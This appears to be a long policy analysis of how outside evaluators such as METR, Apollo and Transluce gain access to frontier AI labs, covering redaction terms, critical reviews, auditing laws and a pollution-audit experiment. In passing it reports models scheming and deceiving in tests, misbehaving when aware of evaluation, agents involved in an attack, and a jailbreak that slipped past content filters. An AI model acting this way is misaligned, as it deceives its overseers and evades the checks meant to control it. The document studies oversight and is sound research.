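These redactions shouldn't be treated as typical of what embedded evaluators will face at Anthropic. The assessment began two months before the company announced employee-like access for six METR staff, and Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information from it. The terms announced in October are narrower, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication, and can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, such as customer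 data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic decides what falls into each category, according to EconoTimes, so the protection depends on how broadly the company interprets the categories. An analysis of research bottlenecks doesn't obviously fit any of the three examples, but it might fall under another category or contain details that do. A report written entirely under the October terms would be a better test of them.

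### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's November agreements cover Apollo Research, METR, and two organisations that study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. No assessor gets full access, because OpenAI sets each one's access according to what its evaluation needs.

Apollo has the most detailed published remit. Its team will check the four claims about subversion that Apollo had wanted developers to be able to make. Subversion means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The claims concern training, testing, internal use and detection.

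For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. It also promised records of how its staff had intervened in training. Apollo had argued that evaluators need such records to tell whether engineers removed a bad tendency or only taught the model to hide it.

The selection of logs matters most for the claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use, because a single clear attempt in the logs left out would disprove it. Apollo would need to know how OpenAI chose the logs, and ideally draw its own sample, before treating the result as strong evidence.

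Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three claims. According to Apollo's account of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect an unwelcome conclusion better than they protect the evidence for it. Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI will nearly always have another reason to ask for a redaction. Apollo can at least explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

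Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a team saw a warning sign during training and carried on, Apollo could look for the warning in the training records or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If the records didn't show the warning and OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused an attestation and how this limited its conclusions.

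The rule has a sensible basis, since employees can be wrong and a report that repeats a mistaken remark could do real damage. But some of the most useful things employees know are never written down, and OpenAI can keep those out of the report.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. It will look specifically for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, which gives it more freedom than checking a fixed list of claims would. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of the company's monitors.

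*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much smaller task, a six-week review by the nonprofit Transluce of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is purely internal, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also study selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part.

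Transluce must ask OpenAI for any additional access. It will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how any refusals affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

But Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is more serious than the right to redact because it covers a whole class of findings, however they are worded. The Hugging Face attack began during internal testing, and if Transluce found a similar danger in a model that OpenAI had not released, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

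Goodfire is the least like an auditor. It will study the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work shouldn't count as an independent check.

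The table sets these agreements beside the two at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Time | Scope | Payment | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, acceleration assessment | Internal research data, private risk report, about 15 interviews | 12 August to 29 October | How much AI speeds up research | None, apart from free tokens | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could describe the effect |
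| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Internal tools, similar to the company's own risk assessors | Ongoing since October | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR refuses cash from AI companies | No veto, redactions only in set categories, METR may criticise them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training records, monitors and approved staff | Four months | Four claims about subversion | Apollo usually charges market rates | Two reports, no redactions merely for unfavourable findings, attestation rule |
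| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Unclear | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | METR refuses cash from AI companies | OpenAI's general protocols |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI can request redactions, no results on internal-only models |
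| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some findings public |

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

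Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo, it has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. An employee with bad news may be less willing to share it if the company will know about the conversation beforehand.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

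All of that may be true, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept the promise. Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Employees can usually read the company's messages and speak to colleagues without a manager approving each one. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to Сизов.

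OpenAI has better reasons for some restrictions than for others. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer could still reasonably want its secrets to stay on its own machines. That would justify making assessors work on company devices, but it is a much weaker reason to control which employees they can talk to in the building.

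The pilots may still lead to something closer to what was promised. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. Transluce's six-week pilot was only beginning in early December, and Apollo's four-month pilot will last into 2027, so it is too early to judge the agreements by their reports.

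### A short investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An outside investigation after an incident needs different access from a test of a new model. Three researchers spent six days investigating seven agreed questions about the attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They could not query the main model involved.

The evaluators could study what the agents did and wrote, which no outsider with an API account could have seen. But without access to the model, they could not rerun the situation with one instruction changed to test whether that instruction had caused the behaviour. They also could not repeat it a hundred times to learn whether the attack was a rare accident or something the model did often. Those may be the most important questions for a company that wants to prevent another attack.

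Six days also leaves little time to follow up surprises. If the investigators had noticed something important that none of the seven questions covered, pursuing it would have taken time from work they had already agreed to do. In July, METR had published an outline of the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer and the access it might need, which suggests that the lack of a plan was not the main obstacle.

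The investigation was still worth doing, since the alternative was to rely entirely on OpenAI's account of its own failure.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information with an outside group. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers published a letter they had sent to the company's leaders and warned that the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

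Both sides could be right. A company has to be able to stop employees from giving its secrets away, and it can't let each employee decide which secrets matter. But colleagues who see three safety researchers lose their jobs may become more cautious even about conversations that the rules allow. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were proportionate without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied.

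The case matters for embedded evaluators because they depend on employees who are willing to talk. A good agreement could make talking safer by giving staff someone they are authorised to tell, so they don't have to choose between silence and breaking the rules. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does this for employees on the approved list. An employee who isn't on the list has to expect OpenAI to learn of the approach, and after October may decide it isn't worth the risk.

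### Google, Meta and the other developers

Google and Meta have given METR access to internal models, but for a much shorter exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers that exercise, which ran from 16 February to 16 March and also included Anthropic and OpenAI. All four companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought.

Redactions caused much less trouble in that report than in the one on Anthropic's research. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference. METR was studying the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. A company can let an evaluator describe a weak monitor without telling competitors how to train a better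 model, but evidence about why its research is speeding up comes close to showing them how to speed up theirs.

If so, what evaluators give up for deep access depends heavily on the question they are studying. They can expect to publish more about a company's safeguards than about its rate of progress, so the public will have to take more on trust about progress.

METR's list of companies it has worked with on risk assessments also includes Amazon, but not Microsoft or xAI. None of Microsoft, xAI, Google or Meta appears to have announced an agreement like Anthropic's by early December 2026.

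## Whether critical findings by cooperating evaluators answer the worry

Critics of access granted by developers fear that an evaluator who needs a company's permission will withhold bad news. One answer is that such evaluators have published plenty of it. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and Apollo Research once advised Anthropic not to release a version of a model. How far this answers the fear depends on what the evaluators criticised and how much the criticism harmed the company.

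### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several flaws in the survey. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could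 not have shown that the risk was very low. The wording may also have influenced the answers, since in one table employees were asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to those five and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An outsider could have criticised the small sample using public documents, but discovering that an answer was missing required access.

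METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered only full automation of research, but AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence, but its own tests of the model supported that conclusion. So did months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

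In November, METR contradicted Anthropic on a point with more practical consequences. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's August report had put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold.

Two earlier reviews concerned sabotage by the models themselves. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that Claude Opus 4 might act on harmful aims almost instinctively, without writing out the reasoning Anthropic relied on to expose them. In March 2026, METR (2026) worried that Opus 4.6's awareness of being evaluated had weakened its alignment tests, and noted some mild misbehaviour those tests had missed.

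In all four reviews, METR criticised steps in the argument but accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk. The conclusion may have been right each time. But METR has not yet had to publish the most damaging finding a reviewer could make, that the risk from a model already in use is too high, and nobody knows how Anthropic would react if it did.

An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 and 3. METR says the numbers fell because Anthropic's final report addressed many of METR's complaints, which is what a review is supposed to achieve. Readers can't check this explanation, because the numbers would also have fallen if METR had softened its review.

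METR handled this much better in May 2026. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to rely on the original. It also explained in an appendix which issues it had removed and why. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This made a quiet veto harder, since outsiders would have noticed if METR had announced a review and never published it.

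### Warnings about a model and its safeguards

Apollo Research was blunter in 2025. After testing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot internally or externally, because it schemed and deceived so often in the tests. Anthropic included this advice in the system card it published with the model that May. It said that its own tests had found similar problems, and that it had mostly fixed them in the released version.

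Both organisations deserve credit for publishing the advice. But it was about a version that Anthropic was already replacing, so the company could present the problem as solved. Publishing the same advice about the finished model a few days before launch would have been far more damaging.

The UK's AI Security Institute also needs developers' permission for its deeper tests. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that testers from the institute and its American counterpart had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's filters missed them. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards in response, rather than only blocking that attack. But government testers can't always confirm that a repair works, as the British institute's incomplete test of GPT-5.5 showed.

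### What companies do with the findings

These cases are well known, and companies may respond to them more visibly than to most. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, looks for a broader answer. Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits, wrote it with three co-authors. It draws on 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026.

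Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The team searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. The team also documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

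Companies may have acted on more findings than this, because the study counts only responses that they announced and credited. For example, METR said in May that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of fast progress without full automation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The new threshold, which took effect in July according to Cotra, covers that possibility. Anthropic might have changed it because of METR's review or for its own reasons.

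The study also mixes findings by invited evaluators with findings by people who needed no invitation, so it can't show whether companies listen more to the evaluators they let in. If companies do, an evaluator has a legitimate reason to protect its access, because a private warning might get a fault fixed when a public one would be ignored. The public would then have to trust that the private warnings were frank.

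Anthropic's handling of the early-warning threshold was less clear-cut. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had predicted that if a leading developer's model crossed a risk threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic did not ignore the threshold, and told investors shortly before METR's November review came out that it might "imminently" meet it. But METR thought Anthropic might already have met it.

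The strongest evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism is that it kept inviting METR back. A few months after the May review, it gave METR deeper access to study how fast its research was moving, and then provided offices and internal tools for six staff. A company that punished criticism this severe would have reduced METR's access. To make other responses equally visible, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a follow-up report on which of an evaluator's recommendations they intend to adopt, with a plan, and then report their progress.

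### What METR left out of its Frontier Risk Report

METR itself has supplied the best evidence for the worry. Its Frontier Risk Report, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came with an unusually frank account of how METR produced it. METR first wrote each company a private report. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

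The companies still had a lot of control over what the public learned. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the exercise for any reason, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies removed some interesting supporting details without any mark in the text.

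METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design and the smaller decisions. It had offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

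A careful editor might cut weak and marginal claims about anyone, so it is hard to know how many METR would have kept if it had not needed access from the companies. But these are also the criticisms that an evaluator has most reason to drop if it values its access, and a pattern of small faults can be the first sign of a large one.

Avoiding comparisons probably did the public more harm. METR had seen the internal models and monitoring information of four competitors over the same month, so it was one of the few groups that could have said whose safeguards were weakest. A company with poor safeguards faces much less pressure if readers learn only that the industry has problems. When testers compared how ten public chatbots handled requests for help with violence, the most useful result was the gap between Claude and the others, and the testers needed nobody's permission to publish it.

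METR did not have to disclose any of this, and an evaluator that mainly wanted to please its hosts would have kept quiet. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards in future assessments for what companies must disclose to the evaluator and to the public.

### How much one critical report should change a reader's mind

A calculation with invented numbers can show what a critical report is evidence for. Suppose a reader thinks an evaluator could be one of three kinds. A candid evaluator publishes what it finds. A softener publishes most of the serious faults but trims doubtful or minor criticisms to protect its access. A suppressor usually hides serious faults as well. Before reading the evaluator's work, the reader gives the three kinds probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%.

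The evaluator then publishes a serious, well-proved criticism. Suppose that when there is such a fault to report, a candid evaluator publishes it 90% of the time, a softener 75% and a suppressor 15%. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies each type's starting probability by its chance of publishing, which gives 0.36, 0.30 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.69, gives the new probabilities. The chance that a fault existed is the same for all three types, so it cancels out.

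The table also shows the result for an equally serious but disputable criticism, which an evaluator that softens its findings would be much less willing to publish.

| | Candid | Softener | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of publishing a serious, well-proved criticism | 90% | 75% | 15% |
| After one such criticism | 52% | 43% | 4% |
| Chance of publishing a serious, debatable criticism | 70% | 25% | 5% |
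| After one such criticism instead | 72% | 26% | 3% |

One well-substantiated criticism nearly rules out that an evaluator suppresses critical findings, but it hardly helps the reader tell whether the evaluator reports them candidly or softens them. A second would reduce the probability of suppression to below 1% but leave the probability of softening at about 41%. These figures assume that the two reports are independent evidence, which is doubtful when the same evaluator is criticising the same company.

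METR's May review belongs in the well-proved row, because anyone who reads the survey question can see that "below 50%" is too wide a category. The November review is closer to the debatable row, because METR said only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold. It should therefore count for more than the May review, but less than it would have a year earlier, because Anthropic had since told investors that it was close to the threshold, which made the finding less unwelcome. If an evaluator that softens findings would have published this one half the time instead of a quarter of the time, the probability that the evaluator is candid rises only to 57%.

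The results depend on the starting numbers, and real evaluators don't fall neatly into three kinds. METR published serious findings and admitted to some softening, so it had some features of the first two kinds. Its own account is better evidence of the softening than anything a reader could calculate from its published criticisms.

### Reports that don't exist

Even if readers were certain that an evaluator was candid, they would learn little about the reports it never wrote, because a company can prevent a report without the evaluator hiding anything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten companies join an assessment with a silent exit and two of them have serious problems. Companies with serious problems stay to the end half the time, and the others stay 95% of the time. On average, one company with serious problems and 7.6 without them remain. About 12% of the companies in the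 published report then have serious problems, compared with 20% of those that joined. Readers would get too favourable a picture of the industry even if the evaluator were completely honest about every company that stayed.

The Frontier Risk Report names four participants. Under the terms METR offered, readers would not have heard of a fifth company that joined and then left, though there may never have been one.

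Some companies, such as Microsoft and xAI, have not joined METR's risk assessments, although the heads of both have generally signalled support for embedded evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR's frankness about Anthropic doesn't show what an evaluator would find at either company. It may not even show how frank METR would be there, because all four of the critical reviews concern Anthropic, and a company that asks outsiders to criticise its risk reports is probably more tolerant of criticism than one that doesn't.

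Companies can also select evaluators by choosing which ones to invite back. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones appeared across developers, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Because developers write the system cards, the map would miss any evaluation they chose not to mention. It also doesn't show whether evaluators return because they are good or because they are easy to work with.

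Even the critical reviews were limited in scope. In most of them, METR was responding to a case that Anthropic had written, so the company had already chosen the claims and much of the evidence. For the survey, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October 2026 review, which they based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, as relatively lightweight. In its March pilot at Anthropic, METR looked for problems more freely and found several previously unknown weaknesses, but the pilot consisted of one person working for three weeks on some of the company's monitoring systems.

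The published record is therefore good evidence against the claim that cooperating evaluators routinely bury serious findings, at least at Anthropic, where most of the record comes from. It is weaker evidence about findings that would threaten a launch or reject a company's overall conclusion about risk, because no evaluator has publicly reported such a finding about a finished model. The record does little to answer the worry that evaluators soften their findings, which METR has partly confirmed, or the worry that companies choose who evaluates their models, what the evaluators examine and whether they finish. More candid evaluators could reduce the softening, but they could not make a reluctant company let them in or stop it from quietly withdrawing partway through an evaluation.

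## Changing who grants access and who pays

A law could stop companies from refusing access to outside evaluators, and changing how evaluators are chosen and paid could give companies less influence over the evaluators they admit. By December 2026, lawmakers had placed some limits on companies' power to refuse access but had done almost nothing to change how evaluators are chosen and paid.

### What the law compels

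The EU has the strongest power to require access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The company doesn't choose the experts, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses access. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

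Article 92 gives the Commission a power to investigate, which is narrower than a right to continuous access. The Commission can use it when the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge whether a company complies, or to investigate systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models). "Technical means" could plausibly cover weights, activations and fine-tuning, but the article doesn't name them, so a company could dispute how much it has to provide. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, which would make it hard to use Article 92 on models that a company keeps for internal work, like those involved in the Hugging Face attack.

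The EU's Code of Practice offers more to evaluators who don't work for the Commission. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish findings and follow basic rules. This promise resembles the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But the company writes the selection criteria and picks the evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

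American law on frontier models comes from three states. Dunne (2026) describes their laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California covers transparency, New York adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adds audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but developers can lawfully answer that there was no outside involvement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties. Neither law requires an independent audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's bill once had an audit requirement, but that negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence.

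Illinois kept its audit requirement in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The Act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. From January 2028, each of them must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

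Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the company published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read the material on company premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The company then publishes the report with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety, and has to describe and justify each type of redaction as far as it safely can. The attorney general also gets a redacted copy.

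These terms give the auditor a right to records, but the audit is about compliance. An auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework and whether anyone had the authority to act on the results. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass easily. The auditor would have a much weaker claim to fine-tune the model or read its activations, because the Act doesn't require auditors to judge independently how dangerous the model is.

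The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Levi and colleagues give the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A company that wanted to hide something serious might prefer to pay the penalty, although missing a legally required audit would be more embarrassing than declining a voluntary evaluation.

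California has since started to regulate auditors. Two laws signed in September 2026 set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people can't carry out audits needed for compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would fragment regulation. A registry could keep out incompetent or compromised auditors, but it doesn't give auditors access to frontier developers, because SB 53 doesn't require an audit.

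| Measure | Who gets access | How deep | Who chooses the evaluator | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or its experts | API or other technical means, including source code | The Commission | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators | Chain of thought and the version with fewest safeguards | The company, by published criteria | In use, but voluntary to sign |
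| California SB 53 | No outside evaluator | Published reports only | The company, if it wants one | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside evaluator | Published and incident reports | The company, if it wants one | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | A compliance auditor | Records needed for the audit | The company | Audits start in January 2028 |

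### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

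The reporting line to the board is useful, because an outside evaluator's bad news would reach people who don't run the safety programme. But the Accord is a pledge that creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It doesn't set a level of access or specify who should choose the auditor. A company could satisfy the wording with an auditor who spent a week reading policies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. That is a good question, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could profit from the answer.

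Two weeks before the Accord, a group of campaign organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". Their letter, published by ARI (2026), asked for mandatory, independent audits. One signatory, FAR.AI, might get some of the auditing work.

Congress has considered this but passed nothing. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require third-party audits of frontier developers (EY, 2026) and override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Senate negotiators discussed a power to block unsafe models, also combined with an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety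 talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

If the override banned state rules for three years starting in early 2027, it could cover the dates of Illinois's first two annual audits. Whether outsiders gained or lost would then depend on how the federal audits compared. The Senate's version of the Illinois act addresses part of this problem by letting a developer comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least roughly as strict.

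### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Illinois act bans fees that depend on the result but lets the company pick its auditor. The best evidence on whether such a ban is enough comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat already required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who visited the site, measured emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. The state certified the auditors and limited how many years in a row an auditor could audit the same factory, so the scheme had some of the protections that people now propose for AI.

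The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules. Under these rules, each auditor was assigned by lottery and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, in visits called back-checks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were accurate also earned more. The remaining factories stayed under the old rules, and the researchers took their own measurements there too.

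Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, the main air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors made up passing readings. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters cut the most.

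Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly only under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the old rules, not the honesty of particular auditors, caused most of the false reporting. But the new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the lottery, the pooled money, the back-checks and the bonus.

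### What would carry over to AI

Pooled payment would carry over most easily. Each developer could pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and a public body could use the fund to pay evaluators at a fixed rate. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. Extending the charge to audits would require a new law but no new kind of institution.

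Unlike payment reform, the lottery would address evaluators' fear of losing access. If next year's assignment comes from a draw, this year's report can't affect it. That would protect even an evaluator such as METR, which takes no cash but still needs to be invited back. The people who run the draw could still hold grudges against particular evaluators.

Gujarat had many auditors who could all do the same job, whereas AI has few evaluators, and they specialise. If five equally able groups drew lots each year for five companies, an evaluator would get the same company twice in a row only 20% of the time, so most teams would spend their first weeks learning unfamiliar systems. Drawing lots every three years would waste less of what they learn. For biological risks or interpretability, there might be only two qualified groups to draw from.

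Back-checks are the hardest part to copy. A technician can put a second probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with the legal limit. A second team could check some AI findings in a similar way, by rerunning a benchmark on a saved checkpoint, regrading a sample of transcripts, or recounting the share of agent traffic that went unmonitored. But if an evaluator concludes that a model probably wouldn't sabotage its developer, no second measurement settles whether that is true, and a second team may share the first team's assumptions.

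A regulator could partly get around this by including models with planted faults, like those used in auditing games, among the ones evaluators are given, and seeing which evaluators find the faults. The results would be a reasonable guide to an evaluator's skill and effort, though planted faults tend to be easier to find than natural ones. The results would be a weaker guide to candour, since an evaluator has nothing to lose by reporting a fault that the regulator planted.

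Random selection is also a poor way to decide where evaluators should look. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at some Gujarat factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff already had a good idea of which factories were worst, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits staff chose. For AI, this is an argument for choosing the evaluator at random and then letting that evaluator investigate what it finds suspicious.

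The most important difference is that the law already required the factories to be audited, and the regulator could punish them. The experiment improved those audits. If a frontier developer could still decline to take part, a lottery might make it more likely to decline, because the developer would no longer know who would evaluate it.

### Supervisors who work inside banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who have legal powers that METR lacks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on site all year. A bank can't choose its examiners, limit their questions or make them leave. The OCC can order a bank to change its practices, fine it, and remove its executives.

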